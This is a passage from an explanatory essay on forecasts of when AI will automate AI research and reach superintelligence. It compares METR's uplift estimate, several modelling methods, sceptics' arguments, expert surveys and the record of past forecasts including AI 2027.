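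A 1.7x pace of progress requires an uplift far greater than 1.7x. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), using the example of a doubled pace. If about half of progress normally comes from more computing power, and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. To allow for uncertainty in METR's numbers, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

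Developing better methods takes computing power as well as labour, because researchers need to test their ideas. In the simplest formula, where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power therefore requires labour to become four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks labour may need to be about 10 times as productive after months at the higher pace.

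This is why the August model gave such an outcome a less than 4% chance. With a 2x uplift in August and a five-month doubling time, coding would have been about 2.5 times as fast in November, far short of the tenfold speed-up Greenblatt had linked to a 1.7x pace. The model could reach 1.7x by November only in rare runs where AI was already far more useful than the forecasters believed.

The result also contrasts with the check against the scenario. In August the world was behind *AI 2027* on most measures, but on this measure it was now five months ahead. When the team used its model to recreate the scenario's trend, an AI-driven pace of 1.7x appeared around April 2027.

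The November dates come partly from a model that Lifland and colleagues know is wrong, but they have not yet established why. They tried different inputs and changes to the model's structure and suggested some leading explanations, but they call this analysis highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions from it. They also published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warn that their work may contain modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

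### Six ways to a date for SAR

The team used six methods to estimate when SAR would arrive:

| Method | How it works | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste | Continues the recent rate of progress in a straight line until AI has the taste of top researchers | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Continues the growth in how much uplift each extra point brings | July or December 2027 |
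| Tom Davidson's toy model | Lets research by AI feed on itself | During 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Continues the company's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift | Continues the exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from the filtered model. The team took the existing model, kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November 2026, and looked at when SAR arrived in them. This is a reasonable way to update on a surprising result, but even Kokotajlo's version had few runs that fast, and they are unusual in other ways too. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September, so it had less improvement left to make before SAR. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved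 later, because the remaining runs had been accelerating less steeply.

The straight-line method for research taste is a simplified version of the same model. It leaves out any further acceleration from automation and still gives 2027, so it is more informative for anyone who doubts that the feedback will continue. The two dates differ because one calculation allows for uncertainty about the inputs.

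The estimate of uplift per ECI point, and therefore the date, depends on when the speed-up began. If staff reports of their uplift are accurate, the method gives December. If almost all the speed-up came in the past year, the curve is steeper and the date moves to July.

Davidson's toy model assumes that better software alone can sustain the feedback. Under that assumption, it gives superintelligence in about a year, and therefore SAR before that. The model is not evidence for the assumption, which is one of the main points in dispute.

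### Which results are independent

Six methods mostly agree on 2027, but several of them share a source, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The filtered model takes both of its main numbers, the pace and the 80%, from METR. The straight-line method projects the faster recent pace, and the team used the filtered model to decide which inputs to the straight-line method were plausible. The method based on ECI points also has to account for the recent speed-up. If METR's estimate is too high, all three dates are too early.

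Outsiders can check only part of that estimate. 凤凰网 reports the team's caution that a published curve supports the 1.9x, but there is much less public evidence for the 80% and so for the 1.7x. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew the curve and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted the points quite well. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, the AI-driven pace would be 1.5x. Mowshowitz asks why forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph.

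Tadepalli doubts the 80%. METR found that growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration, but it did not rule out growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. If experimental computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, a model by Greenblatt implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power. AI would then still be an indirect cause, but the filter would select runs in which AI contributes more directly than it really does.

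The last two methods in the table do not rely on METR's estimate, and they give later dates than most of the others: late 2027 and mid-2028. Both leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier. Self-reports, however, may make the dates too early. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast. That figure excludes whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but it is still far below the roughly 10x that Cotra's reasoning requires.

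Those two methods are not fully independent either, because both use information from Anthropic about its own work. An error in Anthropic's description of its research could affect both. Neither method shows that Anthropic's rivals are moving as fast.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a small attempt to measure uplift without relying on people's impressions. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and asked them all to make a program for fine-tuning an AI run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. The pilot used a single task and compared only the two AIs, so it did not measure uplift over working without AI. However, repeating the experiment with each new model would give the doubling time that Kokotajlo had to estimate from staff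 surveys.

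## The case for later dates

Most people who doubt the 2027 date still expect AI to keep improving quickly. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the early forecasts into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world shortly after they arrive. Williams is sceptical, partly because this would be the largest and fastest change in human history, and predictions like that rarely come true. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that the forecasters are wrong about speed and scale, and that none is decisive, so a reasonable sceptic has to allow that the early forecasts might be right.

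The sceptics also disagree about where the early forecasts go wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accept most of the reasoning and mainly doubt that everything will happen by the end of 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil doubts that automating research would speed it up as much as the forecasts require. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, think institutions will determine how fast the world changes, whatever AI can do.

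### Soon, but perhaps not in 2027

Mowshowitz differs only slightly from the AI Futures Project, putting the odds of SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than even. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028, and he expects TED-AI to follow SAR quickly. He doubts that any such date can be very precise, because past measurements of AI progress are noisy and a small error in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way. He therefore rejects plans that assume the crucial events will come after 2027, as well as plans that fail if those events come later.

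The arrival of SAR in 2027 would be only weak evidence against his forecast. If his estimate is 45% and a rival's is 60%, the event favours the rival's by 4 to 3. A slowdown would be stronger evidence against him, because he expects AI to advance far faster in 2027 than in earlier years. If evaluators found at the end of 2027 that the leading companies had fallen back to their early 2025 pace without anyone deliberately slowing them down, he would have been wrong about the trend as well as the date.

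Patel has changed his mind much more. In June 2025 he published an essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast website, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, which described continual learning as a huge bottleneck. Continual learning means getting better at a job by doing it. A new employee makes mistakes, hears what was wrong with them and is more useful six months later. AI systems at the time did not learn this way, and a user who wanted better work from one could do little except rewrite the instructions. Patel thought this made the systems much less useful than their intelligence suggested. That summer, in an interview on the Limitless Podcast, he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040.

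Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that earlier that year he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

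AI's progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel recalls that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could solve almost no problems from a high-school competition in 2024. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel had once asked Dario Amodei why models that knew so much about so many fields never connected ideas from them to make discoveries, but models now do this in mathematics.

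The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. AI is starting to automate proof, but there is very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value a new concept such as group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI company mostly wants a recipe that produces a better model, and it can use one without knowing why it works.

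Patel's example of such a discovery is the transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models are based. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen the promise of attention, its central mechanism. If important advances often come from combining published ideas, an AI that has read everything and never gets tired should find many of them. But one example picked with hindsight is weak support for this, because it leaves out the combinations that looked equally promising in 2015 and led nowhere.

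*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a more serious difficulty raised by a reader, Cindy Wu. An AI can work towards a higher score only after someone has defined the score, and Wu thinks that turning a vague goal into a number the AI cannot game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers that good measures already exist. The most basic is how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. A company could also measure how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

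Wu's objection also concerns data, as does the doubt Tadepalli describes about whether AI can get from SAR to TED-AI without data from other fields. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested part of this by comparing training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly because AI researchers had become better at filtering text and generating it artificially, which required no expertise in other fields. The result covers only pre-training and public datasets. It doesn't show whether AI also needs records of skilled professionals at work to master the later, more specialised parts of their jobs.

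Patel still holds his earlier argument about learning. He thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything, and he observes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as his video editor. He now expects this weakness to disappear, however, because he expects AIs doing AI research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce AI that is capable in the general way that people are.

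His forecast therefore depends on AI research being like mathematics, and an early test at the research group Epoch AI gives some reason to doubt that it is. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that AI models that tried to invent a training technique achieved at most 15% of the gains from one that human researchers had recently devised. If at the end of 2027 AI is still solving famous mathematical problems but is still this bad at inventing new methods, the comparison will look mistaken, even though the couple of years Patel predicted will not quite be over.

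### A decade or more

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, argued for a later date in an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast. It was published in October 2025 under the title *AGI is still a decade away*. He said the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. AI agents could not yet use a computer reliably, and they did not remember what people taught them. He expected it to take about ten years to fix all such shortcomings.

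He based this partly on his experience with self-driving cars, where an impressive demonstration came many years before a dependable product. Raising a system's reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much effort as reaching 90% did, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much again. This extra reliability matters in long jobs because errors accumulate. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time.

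Karpathy gave this interview before most of the evidence that changed other forecasters' estimates in 2026, and AI agents have since become much better at long software tasks. Owen and Bye list his later project autoresearch, in which AI experiments with ways to improve a defined score, among the signs that AI can already do parts of AI research. Such work is easy to check, so it does little to settle his argument about memory and reliability, and further famous proofs wouldn't settle it either. If an AI did an ordinary office job for several months in 2027, remembered every correction and rarely needed a person to step in, that would be strong evidence that his estimate of a decade was too long.

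Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, used to expect an even longer wait. In April 2025, when he and Tamay Besiroglu were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, they told Patel that AGI was three decades away. Erdil had also debated the question with Matthew Barnett for Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. According to a *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil thought AI would take at least 30 to 35 years to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15.

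They disagreed mainly about agency, the ability to pursue a goal competently through many changes in circumstances. If agency is much harder to build than specialised skill, AI could outdo mathematicians at proofs long before it could run a small business. The gap between GPT-6's mathematics and its video editing fits this view, but it also fits Barnett's, because AI may gain different abilities at different times and still gain them all soon.

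Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040 by November 2026, when he debated Daniel Kokotajlo. His forecasts have clearly moved earlier, but it is hard to say exactly how far because he has used different milestones at different times. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives odds of around 20%, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

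Erdil traces most of this gap to one idea, the software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI repeatedly improves its own software, using a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, until it is many orders of magnitude more efficient. Something like ten years of progress happens in six months. He thinks the evidence is too thin to justify much confidence in this scenario, and gives it a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years.

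Suppose AI has taken over all the research at a company and doubles the efficiency of the company's methods in six months.

| How long each further doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|
| 30% less than the one before, because the AI keeps getting better at research | 19 months |
| The same as the one before | 5 years |
| 30% more than the one before, because good ideas become harder to find | 21 years |

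In every row, AI does all the research, so someone could expect a company to automate AI research in 2027 and still expect superintelligence to take a decade or two.

Kokotajlo replied that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, although it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, though he is somewhat uncertain. He thinks the weaknesses of current AI, such as needing enormous amounts of data to learn something, would then disappear fairly quickly, resulting in AI that learns flexibly from all kinds of experience.

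This is a good reply to the view that slow learning is a permanent obstacle, because AI researchers would be working on learning methods. It is weaker against Erdil because it assumes the acceleration he questions. Kokotajlo's odds also require high confidence in both stages. If the chance that AI research became fully automatic in time and the chance that a large enough acceleration followed were each 75%, the chance of both would be only 56%.

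Kokotajlo gave at least a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20%. If one happens by then, it will favour Kokotajlo's view by at least 2.5 to 1, and if not, that will favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1. Neither result would be overwhelming evidence. Both men agree that their odds are not hugely far apart and that even the lower number is high enough for society to need a serious plan.

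Some evidence should come sooner. Erdil's position would be much harder to defend if, by the end of 2027, a company had automated its research and then made several years' worth of progress in a few months with roughly the same chips and data. If the company automated its research but progress didn't speed up that much, Kokotajlo would have been right about when automation would happen and Erdil about its effect.

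Erdil also made testable predictions. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. These are ambitious predictions about agency for someone with such a late median. If AI falls short, Erdil will have been too optimistic about the near future, and the case for 2027 will look even weaker.

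### When capability is not the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan asked instead how long a new technology takes to change the way people live. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They objected to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They distinguished improving AI methods from developing useful products and from getting those products adopted, and expected the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

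By November 2026 the emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation that will study both AI progress and the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. They still hold the earlier essay's central claim that society will change only as fast as people and organisations do.

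Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups for ignoring half of the problem. One group assumes that superintelligence would be powerful enough to overcome every practical obstacle. Many chief executives of AI companies talk this way and so, to the researchers' surprise, do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. The other group treats today's professions and rules as fixed and wants AI to fit around them.

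Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Sceptics reply that the slow part is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials cause the delay, but think the discussion should go on to ask whether computer simulations could do some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change to accept the results. The delay therefore depends partly on choice, and a forecaster would also have to predict how quickly institutions will reform.

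An AI could be better than every doctor in 2027 and still not be allowed to treat anyone for years, so delays like these don't show when AI will surpass human thinking. A second argument by Kapoor and colleagues matters more for that date. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and its performance on open-ended work, and most tests of progress towards self-improvement measure only work that is easy to check. To test open-ended work, Kapoor's team had an AI system research the questions behind two computer-science papers and write its own papers. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) reports that the researchers who wrote the originals gave the AI's versions 2 and 1 out of 6. Kapoor concluded that the full automation of open-ended research was still a long way off.

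The argument about slow institutions has an obvious weakness as a reason to expect a late date, because AI research happens inside a few companies that build the technology, understand it and want to use it. They can try a new model on their own work without patients, trials or customers, so recursive self-improvement could begin without wider adoption. Patel's argument relies on this. He points out that well-defined coding is a small part of information technology, which he puts at 1% of the economy, but he expects narrow progress in AI research to produce AI that is better at everything else.

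These companies have adopted AI faster than hospitals and law firms reorganise their work. Patel cites OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who use AI most heavily, whose use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development that Claude leads rose, by the company's own measure, from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August.

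This reply refutes the claim that institutions must delay SAR, but Kapoor and colleagues do not explicitly make that claim. It does not answer their argument about open-ended work, because a company can adopt an AI researcher overnight and it may still choose poor experiments. Quick adoption also does not shorten clinical trials. The reply becomes weaker after SAR if better AI depends on what people in other professions know, because AI companies would then need the cooperation of slow institutions they could previously ignore.

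Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, and the results could clearly contradict their argument about open-ended work. If experts in 2027 start to judge the AI's papers as good as their own, on questions with no answer to check against, the chasm will have closed much sooner than they expect. Their claim about institutions is harder to test by then because it concerns change over many years. It would look doubtful if a heavily regulated field changed dramatically within months of a new model's release, such as hospitals handing most diagnosis over to AI in a single year. If AI passes the best human experts in 2027 and most people's working lives look much the same that December, both the early forecasters and Kapoor and colleagues could claim to have been right.

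## Expert surveys and the record of past forecasts

The forecasters discussed so far are a fairly small group, and many of them respond to one another's work. Surveys cover hundreds or thousands of people, and the median dates in the largest ones fall around the middle of the century. But the answers in the surveys described here are older, all given before the autumn of 2026, when METR reported on Anthropic's pace and AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

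### What the surveys found

The most recent forecast dates for AGI come from the eighth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Their median forecasts were also an 80% chance before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

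Quoting 2050 alone overstates the panel's confidence, because the date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Taking half of the remaining 80%, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They also imply about a 20% chance by 2039, and the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, since the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

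AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. The 2047 date that Sarma and colleagues cite comes from its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. A year earlier, the combined forecast for the same question was 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which may explain part of the 13-year change. The combined forecast from 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

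AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 published researchers again in December 2024 but did not post the results until 21 months later, in September 2026. By then, events had made at least one of the answers out of date.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result doesn't show when they expect superintelligence, because someone could hold that view whether they expect it in 2027 or in 2060.

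Who is asked can matter as much as the question. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest ran a forecasting survey using AI Impacts' definition of human-level AI, and half of the 421 participants expected such AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that most participants had come through the site's newsletter and its posts on X, and that most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. People who already expect dramatic change are more likely to follow a newsletter about it and to take part in a forecasting survey.

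Who is invited and what they read beforehand can skew a poll of specialists. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the organisers of *Survey of AI safety leaders* had invited people partly because they agreed with a set of ideas, given them memos by the ideas' best-known advocates, and then polled them. The reader guessed that the participants represented about 30% of thinking in the field.

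| Survey | When | Who answered | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 researchers | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2060 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 researchers | The same | 2047 |
| AI Digest | Around the start of 2025 | 421 volunteers | The same | 2030 |
| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if this century |
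| LEAP | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if this century |

The LEAP dates are surprisingly late. The experts' median is later than the one researchers gave AI Impacts in 2023, even though the experts answered more than two years later, after a great deal of progress, and were asked about an easier milestone. LEAP's AGI needs no physical skills, can cost more than a human worker and can fail at some tasks.

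### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways and puts the two questions to different participants. Some give a date for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others give a date for "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. The median for full automation in the 2022 survey was 2164.

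AI Impacts' definition requires only that the machines could be built, so the need for employers to adopt them, which Sarma and colleagues point to, should not explain the gap between the two dates. Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. They may also have pictured exercises like translating a page when asked about "every task", and a nurse or a judge when asked about "any occupation". Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the results "full of contradictions". A change of wording that should make no difference moved the median by more than two generations, so it would be a mistake to treat either date as a settled expert view.

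AI Impacts also asks for forecasts in two ways. It gives some participants a year and asks how likely the milestone is by then, and gives others a probability and asks by what year the milestone will be that likely. A consistent person would give matching probabilities and years either way, but few people have worked these out before being asked.

Analysts must make more choices to turn the replies into a single date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts then fit a smooth curve to each researcher's three points and combine the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 95%, 40% and 30%. An analyst who averages these answers gets 55%, so the group's median date falls before 2050. If the analyst takes the middle answer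 instead, the chance is 40% and the median date falls after 2050.

For LEAP's AGI question, panellists predict when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. This complicates the forecasts, because someone who expects AI to meet the definition in 2040, but expects most of the panel to agree only in 2043, should answer 2043. However, it also lets the organisers check the outcome by asking the panel. The question uses professionals' 2025 performance as the standard, so the target doesn't rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help.

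An early LEAP question caused more serious confusion. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid version, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels that deserve a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. The institute's first summary reported that the average expert gave this version a 23% chance. The blogger titotal, who had also gone through the code of the April 2025 model, noticed that panellists had instead estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the closest match to actual progress.

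An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might have answered 23% because they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might have given the same answer because they saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would call it rapid. The closest of three descriptions can also be inaccurate, so the panel could unanimously choose "rapid" even if the cancer cures in that description had not happened. The institute has since corrected the summary.

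### How the forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047, but many of the same people also made predictions that can now be checked. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, reviewed 18 months of these predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that most of the wrong ones had predicted slower progress than occurred.

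| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | LEAP's experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by early May 2026 |
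| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous unsolved problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's figures for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist was further off. The measured time horizon reached the panel's forecast while the survey was still open. METR published the 3.1-hour result, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May, three days before the survey wave closed and with more than seven months of the forecast period left.

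The largest miss is in the last row. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts' researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI did it in less than two years. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

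Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects two more points every six months would predict 12% two and a half years after the 2% score. If the score doubles every six months instead, it will reach 64% by then.

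Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the same pattern in an earlier tournament, held in 2022, about threats to humanity's survival. Participants underestimated AI progress across the questions that have come due, and superforecasters did so more than others. Language models did better than forecasters expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters do well in tournaments largely by assuming that things will change less than excited people think, and in this case the habit misled them.

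Superforecasters seem to have become less cautious about AI. In summer 2025, and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.5 to 7.9, about twice the rise in the experts' average. In the eighth wave, they also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Their date for AGI therefore doesn't just reflect their earlier caution.

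The volunteers in AI Digest's survey, who expected human-level AI early, forecast AI test scores well. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exact for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for a set of machine-learning research problems. Their forecasts were too low for computer use and cybersecurity competitions, and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, where they expected 88% and the best AI scored 81%. Some months after the volunteers made their forecasts, Todd predicted only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel predicted lower scores still. At least on this test, the volunteers were more accurate than the more carefully chosen panel.

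Even they badly underestimated AI revenue. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. But many participants had also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold.

Todd finds that company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. He suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted powerful AI in about 22 months. If the same ratio applied, it would arrive between early 2027 and autumn 2030. This estimate is rough because Todd's rule comes from short-range predictions about much narrower achievements.

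### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. For each one, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario, with 1x meaning exactly on schedule. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025, and in the scenario a leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so the rise took about six months instead of about two, a third of the predicted pace.

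The overall grade of 65% that they first reported averages the results across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%, but they considered these worse indicators and led with the lowest figure. For progress up to August, Todd cites a range of 70–90% from the AI Futures Project's update. He counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

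Some of the grades depend on what counts as the prediction. The scenario's published graph of time horizons contained an error. AI progressed at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times when measured against a typical run of the model that the graph was supposed to show. The scenario clearly missed on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 85% by mid-2025 when the best real score was 74.5%. Revenue exceeded the forecast, slightly at first and then by a lot. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion forecast for the scenario's largest company.

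The most important criticism of the grade is that it averages measures that are not equally important to the scenario. A company can earn more than predicted without getting any closer to superintelligence. The average therefore hid how far AI's speed-up of research, which was supposed to drive everything else, had fallen short of the prediction. That prediction has since gone from the scenario's worst result to one of its best, but only because of METR's November report, which has a wide margin of error.

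In the story, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo also applied their grade of 65% to this step and calculated that, at that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, and allowing for this moved the step to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. An average of 65% or 75% doesn't support superintelligence in 2027, because AI would have to catch up with the story to reach it by then.

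### Forecasts that came too early

Forecasters have also expected too much of AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. AI did become good at finding abnormalities in images, as Hinton expected, but he was wrong to treat this as most of the job, which also involves deciding which scan a patient needs, performing procedures and taking responsibility for the diagnosis. In March 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. At the end of that year, AI was ahead of most people in some subjects but could not do many things that an ordinary office worker can.

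Hinton and Musk both predicted that AI would surpass humans in general, and both took a narrower success as a sign that this was close. Todd's list of underestimates contains very few such forecasts. It consists mostly of forecasts about test scores, task lengths and revenue, which can be checked soon and with little dispute. His conclusion that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress is sound for those measures, but a list of predictions like Hinton's and Musk's would support the opposite conclusion.

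Todd and most of the other forecasters he looked at correctly expected that AI would not have had large effects on GDP or employment by now. People who expected AGI early mostly agreed on this with people who expected it late, so the result doesn't favour either side. The volunteers in AI Digest's survey did overestimate public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

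Daniel Kokotajlo's record is similarly mixed. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews the story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Kokotajlo foresaw that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, and that companies would shape what chatbots say about their feelings. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, but neither happened as he described. *AI 2027* has a similar weakness. In its scenario, China centralises its AI research by mid-2026, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete with one another.

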